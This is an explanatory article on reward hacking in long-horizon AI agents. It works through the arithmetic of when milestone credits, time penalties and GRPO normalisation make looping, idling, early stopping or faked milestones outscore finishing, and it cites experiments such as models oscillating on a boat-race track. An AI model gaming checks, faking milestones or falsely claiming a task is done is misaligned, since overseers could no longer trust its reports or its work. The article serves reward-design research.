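# Reward hacking in long-horizon AI agents: looping, idling, stopping early and gaming milestones

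## What is reward hacking, and what does a long task change?

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises an AI system's measured score without achieving what its designers meant the score to measure. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system makes attempts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In a much-cited case, an AI playing a boat-racing video game got points for collecting items as well as for winning. It circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race.

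Language models now work on tasks that take hours. Developers often give them some credit for intermediate steps, perhaps deduct points for time or errors, and check the work once the model reports that it has finished. Any of these scoring rules can make some other behaviour score higher than finishing the task.

### How an agent acts and how training changes it

An agent here is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing actions and reading the results. Suppose an online shop adds tax twice whenever a customer uses a discount code, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. The agent writes a command to open a file, and the computer returns the file's contents. The agent reads them and writes another command, perhaps to edit the file or run the shop's tests. This continues until the agent reports that it is done or runs out of time or steps. A trajectory is the full record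 of one attempt. The agent's policy is how likely it is to choose each action in each situation, and training changes that policy.

One way to train an agent is by imitation. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent that learned from expert examples in which a person searched, found the results thin and searched again. The agent learned to write tidy-looking queries, but on a real question it searched once, got mediocre results and answered anyway. Reinforcement learning instead grades the agent's own attempts. A reward function, often a program such as a set of tests, scores each attempt, and an update makes actions that led to good scores more likely and those that led to bad scores less likely. The agent can therefore find methods that were not in any example. But the update depends only on the score, so a method that satisfies the program and leaves the task undone is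 reinforced as much as a proper solution. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

The usual algorithm for agents is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the dominant baseline. Under GRPO, the agent makes several attempts at the same task. Training subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the spread of the scores. It then makes actions from above-average attempts more likely and actions from below-average ones less likely.

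If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, and the update favours the two successes over the two failures. If all four score the same, every score equals the average and the agent learns nothing from them. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* that standard GRPO also gives every part of an attempt the same credit. A pointless detour in a successful attempt is therefore reinforced as much as the steps that led to the success.

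An outcome reward is a single score for the final result, such as 1 if the repaired shop passes every test and 0 if it does not. A process reward is any score for steps along the way. It may come from a second model that grades each step, or from milestones, which are intermediate points that a check can recognise, such as the existence of a test that reproduces the double tax. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. Outcome rewards are simple to specify and leave the agent free to find its own route, but they give little information about which steps helped. Process rewards give more, but somebody has to define good work for every step, and each extra term in the score gives the policy one more thing to exploit.

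Outcome rewards can also be gamed, because they don't constrain the steps an agent takes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that call a search tool because the procedure requires it, then guess the answer from what they already know. A correct guess earns the same reward as a researched answer.

### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They separate the true reward, which captures what the designers want, from a proxy, the reward that training actually uses. Write T(π) for the true reward that a policy π earns on average, and P(π) for its average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if the agent has two policies available, π and π′, with

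P(π′) > P(π) but T(π′) < T(π).

A proxy is hackable if an agent can score higher on it while doing worse on the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot can clean three rooms that are equally worth cleaning. If it gets one point each for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen, a choice of rooms that scores higher is never worse for the owner. If it gets a point only for the attic, then cleaning the attic (score 1, one clean room) beats cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (score 0, two clean rooms), and the proxy is hackable. So leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless, but it is not obvious when. More generally, once the agent may also choose between actions at random, with any probabilities, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant.

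Under this definition, a score can be hackable even if a particular agent never hacks it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the definition too restrictive to separate good proxies from bad ones. They start from a base policy, the ordinary behaviour that the designers had in mind when they chose the score. A reasonable proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's.

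On long tasks, that threshold can exclude an agent whose score rises without any useful work. Suppose an agent finished none of its tasks before training, then learns to collect the same partial credit over and over and still finishes none. If only finished tasks have value, its true reward has not dropped below the starting policy's, so by the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues it has not hacked its reward. The older definition does count the scoring rule as hackable, provided that some available policy finishes the task with a lower score.

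Less formal definitions differ in how much exploitation they require. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts only cases where the agent exploits a loophole in the reward function instead of solving the task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes any "effective but unintended way to obtain reward", even exploiting bugs in the environment. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates gaming a badly specified reward from tampering with the process that computes it, a distinction that Skalse and colleagues find somewhat imprecise.

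*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for behaviour a model learns in training, and "specification gaming" for similar behaviour in deployment. The distinction matters when interpreting benchmark results because the score normally doesn't change the agent. Whatever the agent does during the test must therefore come from earlier training or from its response to the instructions.

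The reported rate of reward hacking depends on how it is defined. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, gave agents 20 large software projects with time limits of two to ten hours. They sorted 526 failed attempts by cause and classed 15.4% as reward hacking, which they define as attempts to exploit the checks or the environment. They counted premature termination (7.6%) and running out of time (31.4%) separately, but a broader definition might well include some of the early stops. *SpecBench* (2026) instead measures reward hacking as the gap between an agent's results on the tests it can see and its results on held-out tests, which it cannot see while it works. Less capable models showed larger gaps, which suggests that the measure also picks up code that is not good enough.

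For long tasks, the broad sense of reward hacking is more useful, as long as it covers only behaviour that raises or protects the score. An agent that repeats an action without doing either has failed in some other way.

### Why length matters

Success at the end of a long task is rare. An agent that gets through each of fifty stages with probability 0.9 completes the whole task about once in 200 attempts. In a simulated task that Fu and colleagues built, a single success took more than 12 million samples. They also worked out that, with n stages, each with success probability p, the training signal from an outcome reward shrinks relative to its noise in proportion to p^(n/2). For p = 0.9, that factor is about 0.07 at fifty stages and 0.005 at a hundred. In GRPO, a group in which every attempt fails provides no training signal, and *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage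 in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that most groups fail completely early in training on hard tasks.

This is why designers add milestone rewards. An attempt that reproduced the double tax but failed to repair it can then receive more reward than one that did neither, which gives the agent something to learn from. But Fu and colleagues note that an attempt that reaches many milestones but never the goal may receive more reward than one that reaches the goal by a different route.

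The agent also chooses when to stop. In classic reinforcement learning, the environment usually ends the attempt, because the game is over or the agent has reached the step limit. A language model can end its own attempt, and Yang and colleagues observe that the attempt's length therefore depends on the policy, which training can change. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) compared ways of rewarding web search agents and found that those trained on outcome reward alone made fewer tool calls as training went on. They tended to settle on an answer from the last few steps of a question without thoroughly verifying the question's other conditions.

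A long task also gives an agent time to repeat itself and to find out what the checks cover. One attempt in data from Desai and colleagues contains 877 identical tool calls in a row. They also warn that an agent with access to files and the network can probe any single check for weaknesses. Training can teach an agent to satisfy a check without probing it, though more slowly, because whatever happened to satisfy the check becomes more likely over thousands of attempts.

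The size of a task seems to matter separately from how long it takes. In *SpecBench*, the largest gap between scores on visible and held-out tests was 21 percentage points for tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points for tasks whose solution had more than 25,000. *SpecBench* attributes this to larger programs having more parts that must work together, which creates more places where code can pass the visible tests without doing the job.

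### Four behaviours with more than one cause

In the earlier example of the shop with the double tax, suppose the agent earns credit for writing a test that reproduces the fault, and more credit each time a failing test starts to pass. It receives a small penalty for each command that ends in an error, and a final check runs when it reports that it is done.

Looping is repeating actions, such as breaking and repairing the same test over and over and collecting the credit each time. Idling is spending steps on actions that don't advance the task, such as rereading the same file until time runs out because every real edit risks a penalty. Premature stopping is ending the attempt while required work and budget both remain, usually with a claim of completion. For example, the agent might correct only the one discount code mentioned in the bug report and announce that the fault is fixed. Milestone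 gaming is making a milestone check pass without solving the subtask behind it, for instance by writing a test that fails only because of a misspelt name and presenting it as a reproduction of the fault. Whether any of these earns more reward than an honest repair depends on the size of the credits and penalties and on the agent's chance of success.

Each behaviour can also come from a lack of ability. An agent that misreads the shop's code may write a test that fails for the wrong reason and not notice, and one that has run out of ideas may reread files even when there is no penalty to avoid. In *SWE-Master* (2026), agents received a reward of 1 if their repair passed every test and 0 otherwise. Some kept verifying their work and never submitted it, so they received 0. The paper attributes this mainly to underconfidence, and to overly strict tests that the agents had written themselves.

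False reports of progress can also have causes other than reward hacking. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, ran an agent through 54 cycles of changes under three different ways of deciding which changes to keep. The agent called its change an improvement every time, but measurements showed no gain or a loss in 56% of the cycles. It called its changes improvements even when only an outside measurement determined which ones were kept, which looks more like lenient self-assessment than an attempt to get reward.

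A record of an agent's behaviour is rarely enough to establish its cause. Better evidence of hacking is that the behaviour becomes more common when the score rewards it and fades when the score stops rewarding it. A separate test is needed to determine whether the agent made genuine progress, meaning a change that makes completing the intended task more likely from the current state.

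## When does looping, idling or stopping early earn more than finishing?

A little arithmetic can show whether a scoring rule favours finishing a task. Suppose the agent repairing the online shop may take up to 100 steps. It earns 0.1 for each of four milestones: writing a test that reproduces the double tax, naming the faulty function, making the new test pass, and getting the shop's older tests to pass again. A final check of the whole repair is worth 1. An honest attempt takes 60 steps. It always reaches the four milestones but passes the final check only 30% of the time, so on average it earns

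4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.7.

An agent can earn more by using the 100 steps in other ways, and once it finds such a behaviour by chance, training tends to make that behaviour more common. An agent that never tries the behaviour never learns it, so we can calculate what a rule favours but can't predict from that what a particular agent will do.

### Collecting one milestone repeatedly

Suppose the check for the first milestone gives credit every time a suitable test appears. The agent writes the test by step 10, then needs five steps to delete it and write it again. It can collect the credit 19 times, at steps 10, 15, 20 and so on up to 100, for a total of 1.9. An agent that went straight through the task would earn only 1.4, even if it was certain to pass the final check.

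A capable agent could loop first and then finish the task. The honest route leaves 40 steps unused, enough for eight extra collections, so the agent's expected reward would be 1.2 plus the chance of passing the final check. That is more than it would earn by looping to the end if the chance is above 0.7. Training could then produce an agent that finishes most of its tasks but wastes 40 steps on each, which developers might miss if they looked only at the success rate.

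Making the milestone credits smaller removes the advantage of looping only if the cut is large. If each milestone is worth c, looping earns 19c and the honest attempt earns 4c + 0.3. The two are equal at c = 0.02, so the designer would have to cut the credits to less than a fifth of their original size for the honest attempt to score higher. Rewarding each milestone only once removes this loop, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time bonus can change which of two attempts scores higher.

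### Charging for time

Designers also deduct points to discourage waste. *Long-MDR* (2026), which describes training a research agent, deducts points because long attempts can use up computing power on stalled reasoning or repeated searches.

Suppose each step in the shop carries a penalty of 0.01. If the agent can still collect the first milestone's reward repeatedly, looping for 100 steps earns 1.9 − 1.0 = 0.9, while the honest attempt earns 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. Each round of the loop adds 0.1 in reward and loses 0.05 to the penalty, so the penalty would have to exceed 0.02 a step to make looping a net loss. At 0.02 a step, the honest attempt loses 0.5 on average, so a penalty large enough to stop this loop would also teach the agent not to start work.

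If each milestone pays only once, the loop is gone, but the charge creates a reason to stop early. After 20 steps the agent has two milestones. The steps it has already taken cost the same whatever it does next. Going on to the end costs another 0.4 and brings in 0.2 for the remaining milestones, plus p, the chance of passing the final check. Stopping pays better when

0.2 + p < 0.4, that is, when p < 0.2.

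With p = 0.3, the agent does slightly better by continuing. But tasks in a training set vary in difficulty, and under the same rule, the agent does better on tasks with p = 0.1 by stopping after two milestones. If it can't tell the easy tasks from the hard ones, it may learn to stop early on both.

The time penalty also makes it worthwhile to fake milestones. Suppose the agent can trigger all four checks in 8 steps, for instance by writing a test that fails because of a misspelt name and then correcting the spelling. If it then stops, it earns 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.32, compared with 0.10 for an honest attempt. Without the penalty, the fake would earn 0.4 and the honest attempt 0.7. The honest attempt earns more than the fake if its chance of success rises above 0.52, or if the penalty falls below about 0.006 per step.

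### Penalising wrong answers

Idling pays under a different rule. Take away the milestones and the time charge, and suppose that a correct repair earns 1, a wrong one costs 1, and submitting nothing earns 0. An agent that submits earns

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1

on average, which is negative if p is below 0.5. With a 30% chance of success it loses 0.4 each time it submits, so it does better to reread files until its steps run out. For a penalty of size c the break-even chance is c / (1 + c). A penalty of 0.25 makes silence the better choice below 0.2, and a penalty of 3 makes it the better choice below 0.75.

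The designer may want an agent to submit nothing when it is likely to fail. If a wrong repair would overcharge real customers, an agent with a 30% chance of getting it right perhaps shouldn't submit one. But an agent that learns to submit nothing early in training also stops producing the occasional successes it could learn from.

Under the rule, sitting out the remaining steps and ending the attempt at once without an answer both earn 0. Any penalty for time would make ending at once the better option, and any reward for time would make sitting out the steps better.

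### Constant rewards for each step

More generally, if every step adds a constant reward b, an attempt of T steps receives an extra bT. A positive b favours long attempts and a negative b favours short ones, whatever the agent does in them. If all attempts have the same length, the constant adds the same amount to each and favours none of them. It matters for language-model agents because they can usually choose when to stop.

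Suppose the shop's designer replaces the time charge with a reward of 0.02 per step to encourage persistence. An honest attempt at the normal pace earns 0.7 + 1.2 = 1.9, while doing nothing for 100 steps earns 2.0. Waiting until step 100 to submit the repair earns 2.7, so the best policy still finishes the task, but as late as possible. The difference between working and waiting would be smaller for an agent that has not yet learned to finish reliably.

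A reward can have this bias even if the designer doesn't add a constant. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found it in adversarial imitation learning, where a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell an expert's steps from the agent's. The agent receives more reward for steps that look like the expert's. If D is the discriminator's estimated probability that a step came from the expert, one common reward formula is −log(1 − D), which is never negative. Another is log(D), which is never positive. The agent receives zero after the attempt ends, so ending early gives up further reward under the first formula and avoids further penalties under the second.

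The smallest example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. A looping agent goes from the first state to the second, back to the first, to the second again and then to the goal. The backward step earns close to nothing, since the expert never takes it, but the agent collects the reward for the first forward step twice. With a standard discount of 1% a step, looping earns more than finishing directly whenever the reward for that forward step is more than about 2% of the reward for the step to the goal. In the example it is 63%, and the loop earns about 1.06 against the expert's 0.77.

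Experiments by Kostrikov and colleagues show that the sign of the reward alone can strongly affect what an agent learns. They trained a simulated one-legged robot, whose attempt ends when it falls over, with an untrained discriminator that gave the same answer for every step, so the reward contained no information about hopping. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, because a positive reward for every step was enough to teach it to stay upright. On robot-arm tasks where speed mattered, the positive formula failed completely, even with 600 expert demonstrations. The negative bias appeared with a third formula, which can give positive or negative rewards but starts out mostly negative because the discriminator easily distinguishes an untrained agent from the expert. With this formula, agents often learned to end the attempt early instead of imitating the expert.

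Their remedy was to also learn a reward for the state after an attempt ends, so that ending no longer counted as zero by default. Language-model agents use different rewards, and these experiments don't directly measure how often such agents loop. But the arithmetic depends only on the signs of the rewards and on the agent's control over how long the attempt lasts.

### Potential-based shaping

A one-time payment prevents an agent from collecting the same milestone twice, but it needs a record of what the agent has already collected. An older method makes loops worthless without such a record. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that one form of partial credit leaves the best policy unchanged. Earlier attempts at partial credit had gone wrong in much the same way as the shop's first milestone. In one, a simulated bicycle rode in circles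 because it earned credit for approaching the goal and lost none for moving away.

In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state of the task a number Φ, called its potential. For the shop, the potential could be 0.1 for each milestone currently in place. A step from state s to state s′ then earns, on top of the task's own reward,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount factor γ is the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training of language models sets γ to 1, so a delayed reward keeps its full value. The credit for a step is then the change in potential. An agent earns 0.1 for writing the test, which raises the potential from 0 to 0.1, and loses 0.1 for deleting it.

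Over a whole attempt that passes through states s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_N, the credits add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. A loop ends in the state where it began, so it adds nothing to the total. In the shop, the agent that wrote its test 19 times also deleted it 18 times, so its partial credit comes to 0.1 instead of 1.9.

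With a discount, the middle terms cancel in the same way, leaving γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that single steps in a loop can still earn positive credit. The guarantee is only that going round the loop cannot raise the total.

If the final potential is zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀) for every attempt from the same starting point. Adding the same amount to every total cannot change which policy has the highest average. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016) on the 1999 paper, explains the original proof, which applies the same argument to each state along the way. Let Q(s, a) be the most an agent can earn on average after taking action a in state s. With shaping, this becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in that state,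 the best action is still the best. The value of any other policy shifts by the same amount, so a nearly optimal policy also remains nearly optimal.

The potential doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. A bad one may slow learning by pointing the agent in the wrong direction, but it doesn't change which policy is best. An ideal potential would equal the most reward the agent can still earn from each state, which the designer rarely knows. For tasks with subgoals, Ng and colleagues used a rough estimate. In one experiment, an agent on a grid had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential estimated the remaining steps from the number of flags collected.

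They also proved a limited converse. If the designer knows nothing about how the environment behaves or what it rewards, no other kind of credit for individual steps is guaranteed to preserve the best policy, apart from rescaling the original reward. Another kind of credit may still be harmless in a particular task, but showing this requires some knowledge of the task.

### The end of an attempt

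The cancellation leaves one term that the agent can influence, the potential of the state where the attempt ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits, one that pays 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and another that pays 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the first exit earns 1,000γ and the second earns 100 + 10γ, so for any γ above about 0.1 the agent earns more by taking the exit that pays 0.

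An agent in the shop that stops after two milestones ends with a potential of 0.2 and keeps 0.2, just as it would with ordinary one-time credits. This kind of shaping removes the incentive to loop but leaves the incentive to stop early unchanged.

Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the attempt ends. The last step then cancels all the shaping credit the agent has built up. This has to apply when the agent runs out of steps as well as when it chooses to stop, because the state at the cut-off is also a final state. That state can keep its ordinary potential in attempts that continue past it. Giving no shaping credit for the last step doesn't work, because the agent would still keep what it had earned before that step.

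The following table gives the average total for each behaviour in the shop when every step subtracts 0.01 from the total and the honest attempt has a 30% chance of passing the final check.

| Behaviour | Milestone credit that can repeat | Shaping, final potential kept | Shaping, final potential set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt, 60 steps | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| Rewriting the same test for 100 steps | 0.90 | −0.90 | −1.00 |
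| Stopping after two milestones, 20 steps | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| Faking four milestones, 8 steps | 0.32 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| Stopping at once | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Setting the final potential to zero makes even faked milestones worthless, because the agent has to give back the credit for them. But the best choice in the last column is to stop at once. Shaping doesn't change which choice is best under the original reward, which here offers a 30% chance of earning 1 with a guaranteed penalty of 0.6. The milestone credits had hidden this problem by making stopping less attractive. Without them, stopping after 20 steps gives a higher expected reward than continuing whenever the chance of success is below 0.4, up from 0.2.

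The honest attempt earns the most only if the designer reduces the time penalty to less than 0.005 per step. With no penalty, the honest attempt earns 0.3 and everything else in the table earns 0.

A drawback of that last result is that if all failures earn 0, the total no longer shows which failed attempts got further. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) makes this point about tasks that reward only reaching the goal, and deliberately gives up the guarantee to speed up learning more. Designers who add milestones because success is rare face the same choice, and it matters more with GRPO because of how GRPO compares attempts.

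### Scoring attempts in groups

GRPO scores each attempt against the others in its group. Written as a formula, an attempt with total reward Rᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The advantage sets the direction and strength of the update.

Suppose four attempts all fail the final check and have milestone credits of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.087. The last attempt gets an advantage of (0.3 − 0.15) / 0.087, or about 1.7, and the others get about −0.6 each. (Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which gives 1.5 and −0.5.) If all the credits were ten times smaller, the advantages would be the same, because the mean and the standard deviation would also be ten times smaller.

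In a group of four attempts, the largest possible advantage is 1.7, which a complete success gets when the other three attempts fail identically. A failed attempt that collected two extra milestones can also get 1.7, however small the designer made the credits, so training can reinforce it as strongly as the only success in another group. If it got those milestones by looping or faking, training reinforces that behavior just as strongly.

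A success in the same group would change this. If one of the attempts that earned 0.1 had passed the final check and earned 1.4, its advantage would be about 1.7, and the advantage of the attempt that earned 0.3 would drop to about −0.3. So partial credit matters most when every attempt fails, because nothing else then distinguishes the attempts. In a group of four, the chance that every attempt fails is about 24% if each has a 30% chance of success, and 81% if each has a 5% chance.

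*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested the effect on language-model agents doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Success earned 10 and failure earned 0. At every step, the agents also predicted features of their next observation. They received an extra reward of 0.1 times the change in the prediction's accuracy, so it could add at most 0.1 over an attempt.

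Agents of three sizes learned to make their surroundings predictable. Prediction accuracy rose to 100%, attempts ran to the full 50 steps and success fell to zero. Cutting the prediction reward's coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 did not help, and the advantages in failed groups stayed about as large. When Wang removed the division by the standard deviation from the start of training, the middle-sized agent succeeded in 51.6% of tasks, close to the 49.5% it reached without the prediction reward. Removing the division after an agent had collapsed did not restore its performance.

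Unlike in the shop, the experiment's training program compared up to about 200 individual steps at a time instead of four totals, which allowed advantages of 7 to 9. The potential also depended on the agent's own predictions, so the guarantee of Ng and colleagues would not have applied even without GRPO. Still, the failed groups were necessary for the collapse. When training left them out and kept the division, the agent reached 39.6% success. Random rewards that varied by the same amount but that the agent could not influence lowered success to 23.4% without causing the same collapse. Amplifying a tiny reward did damage in both cases, but the agent settled permanently into useless behaviour only when it could control the reward.

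Leaving out the division lets the designer control the size of partial credit again. The 0.3 attempt then has an advantage of 0.15, or 0.015 if credits are ten times smaller, while a lone success among attempts that earned nothing has an advantage of 0.75. *Long-MDR* drops the division for a related reason, to avoid magnifying small differences in the scores that a grading model gives the agent's answers.

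Neither version can learn from four failures with identical totals, and all failed attempts have identical totals if the final potential is zero and there are no other penalties. In that case, the correction that removes the reward for stopping after reaching some milestones also removes the signal that the milestones were supposed to provide. *Tev* (2026) keeps a quarter of the final potential, despite the risk of rewarding early stopping, so that an attempt that passes earns 1.25 and one that fails always earns less. But a policy that never passes can still earn more on average than one that sometimes does. A policy that passes 10% of the time and otherwise makes no progress averages 0.125, while one that reliably gets almost to the end and never passes averages nearly 0.25.

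Another option is to credit each step separately instead of giving every step the attempt's total. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) describes an attempt of two steps whose potential goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. The total is zero, so crediting both steps with it changes nothing. Crediting them separately makes the first step more likely and the second less likely. Failed attempts can then provide a training signal even when their partial credit sums to zero, but this also means that such credit can change the agent's behaviour.

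## How do agents collect the same partial credit again and again?

An agent can collect the same credit repeatedly when the reward is given for an event that can recur. In the online shop, the first milestone check gave credit each time a suitable test appeared. If the credit depended only on whether the test existed at the end, rewriting it a hundred times would earn no more than writing it once.

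To collect the same partial credit repeatedly, an agent needs an easy way to return to the state before the rewarded step. It sometimes has to undo its own work to get there, but some environments reset themselves.

### The bicycle and the boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, an early paper on partial credit, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. The agent rode in circles. Suppose, in line with the later account of Ng and colleagues, that each metre closer to the goal earns one point and moving away carries no penalty. On a circle ten metres across, the bicycle gets about ten metres closer during one half and about ten metres further away during the other, so each lap earns about ten points and leaves the bicycle where it started.

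In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an early deep learning example, the score comes from hitting targets along the route, not from progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a while. It drove in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as it reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark on the assumption that the score would reflect racing skill.

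DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based, so it changed which policy was best. The boat did not lose the points for a target when it left that target behind.

### A boat race for language models

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, reduces the boat race to a square track with four arrow tiles. The agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile moving clockwise and loses 1 point for every move. The tiles are two moves apart, so a lap takes eight moves and earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. Stepping onto one tile and back off it four times also takes eight moves and earns 4 points. Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, this agent earns no more by stepping back and forth than by racing.

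A potential that depended only on the boat's position would not help, because a full lap also ends where it began and would earn nothing. The potential would have to count the net distance travelled clockwise, so that each step back would take away as much reward as the step forward had earned.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned these environments into text for language models. The model receives the grid as characters and its last few moves, then chooses a direction. Each attempt lasts up to 50 moves. The proxy reward uses the points for arrow tiles, while a hidden score measures clockwise progress. The first two rows below follow from the rules, and the others are the paper's results.

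| Behaviour or model | Proxy reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Laps for 50 moves | about 25 | about 50 |
| Back and forth on one tile for 50 moves | about 25 | about 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.82 | 21.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training on the task | −24.20 | −23.08 |
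| Qwen2.5-7B after training on the task | about 22 | about 0 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without any description of the goal. In one attempt, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two cells from step 36 onwards, and continued even after writing in its reasoning that it had been oscillating.

The evidence is weak for Çağatan and Zhao's claim that this is an exploit. The prompt didn't explain the reward, and GPT-5-mini had no training on the task, so it may have been confused. Its average scores also differ from those of an agent that only looped, which would have a proxy reward of about 25 and a hidden score near zero. GPT-5-mini earned much less reward and made some real progress.

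The training results are clearer. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the proxy reward. All four ended up stepping back and forth on one arrow tile. At the two largest sizes, the proxy reward rose to about 22 and the hidden score ended near zero. None of the models showed this gap before training, which suggests the reward caused it. The 7-billion-parameter result comes from three training runs, while the 14-billion-parameter run ended before it fully converged.

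Both scores rose during training because the untrained models had done worse than standing still. This case therefore counts as reward hacking in the broad sense, but not under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the looping to too little exploration, because the models found the loop at once and never tried a complete lap. They added a bonus for varied output, which changed nothing at a low setting and made the models incoherent at a higher one. They also tried finer credit for individual steps and prompts that encouraged exploration, but report those results only for other environments.

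More exploration would probably not have been enough in the boat race. The paper puts the maximum proxy reward at about 50, which matches the 100-move attempts in the original environment. In 50 moves, a perfect racer earns about 25, no more than a perfect looper. Even if a model had tried both racing and looping, GRPO would have given them nearly equal scores and so would not have favored the laps.

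The loop also isn't specific to language models. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) trained small networks on the hidden score to get well-behaved boat-race agents for an experiment, because a network trained on the proxy reward finds the loop by itself.

### Tool calls that pay and tool calls that are free

Tool calls are easy to repeat, and some designers reward them directly to encourage tool use. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives 0.1 for each turn with a valid tool call, up to a total of 1, while success earns 1 and failure earns −1. If these terms are added at full weight, a failed attempt earns −1 with no calls and 0 with ten pointless calls. The cap keeps every failure below any success, but the first ten calls still add reward whether or not they are useful. The cap was a precaution, and the paper doesn't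 report an agent that repeated calls just to collect the bonus.

*Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) narrows the bonus further for agents that operate desktop software. A call earns it only if it succeeds, does more than read information, and uses a combination of tool and arguments that hasn't appeared earlier in the attempt. An exact repeat therefore earns no bonus, but an agent could still collect it repeatedly by writing 1 into a spreadsheet cell, then 2, then 3, because each call has different arguments.

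Runaway tool use can also appear when repeated calls earn nothing. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained an agent to answer chemistry questions with tools. One experiment rewarded the agent for making the calls in a reference solution, with no penalty for extra calls. Repeating a required call did not raise the score, but any new call might match one in the reference solution.

After 100 training steps, the agent made 18.33 tool calls per question, while the reference solutions needed 3.15 on average. About half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used. It covered 98% of the required tools, but in 97% of attempts it ran out of calls without giving an answer.

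The cure was to make the reward depend on precision, the share of calls that were needed, as well as on recall, the share of needed calls that the agent made. With this change, the agent stayed within 0.1 of the reference number of calls, rarely repeated itself and always finished. *ASTRA* (2026) uses a similar reward for agents that must solve several sub-tasks. If an agent solves m of n sub-tasks with c calls, the combined score, known as F1, is essentially

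F1 = 2m / (n + c).

An agent that solves all four sub-tasks in four calls gets a combined score of 1, while one that takes 20 calls gets 0.33. When ASTRA's experiments rewarded precision alone, agents made very few calls, and training later collapsed. With the combined score, agents made neither too many calls nor too few.

### What happened to Verma's search agent

Verma reports tool-call spamming in a 4-billion-parameter search agent that one author trained in a series of small runs. Two of these runs are easy to confuse.

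In the run where the reward held at about 0.50 while accuracy fell to 19.9%, the reward was the sum of five parts. The agent earned points for an answer that overlapped with the correct one and for an answer supported by the passages it retrieved. It lost points for the number of tool calls, for near-duplicate searches and for malformed calls. The agent could therefore earn the points for a supported answer even when the answer was wrong.

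Verma writes that this agent learned to "search a lot", but the book's table shows about one search per question once accuracy had dropped. More searches would also have lost points. In the same table, the measure of support from retrieved passages is about 88%. The agent seems more likely to have searched once and written an answer resembling whatever it found than to have looped. The run collapsed at step 1302 as outputs grew too long, and again at step 1416 after Verma had doubled the permitted length.

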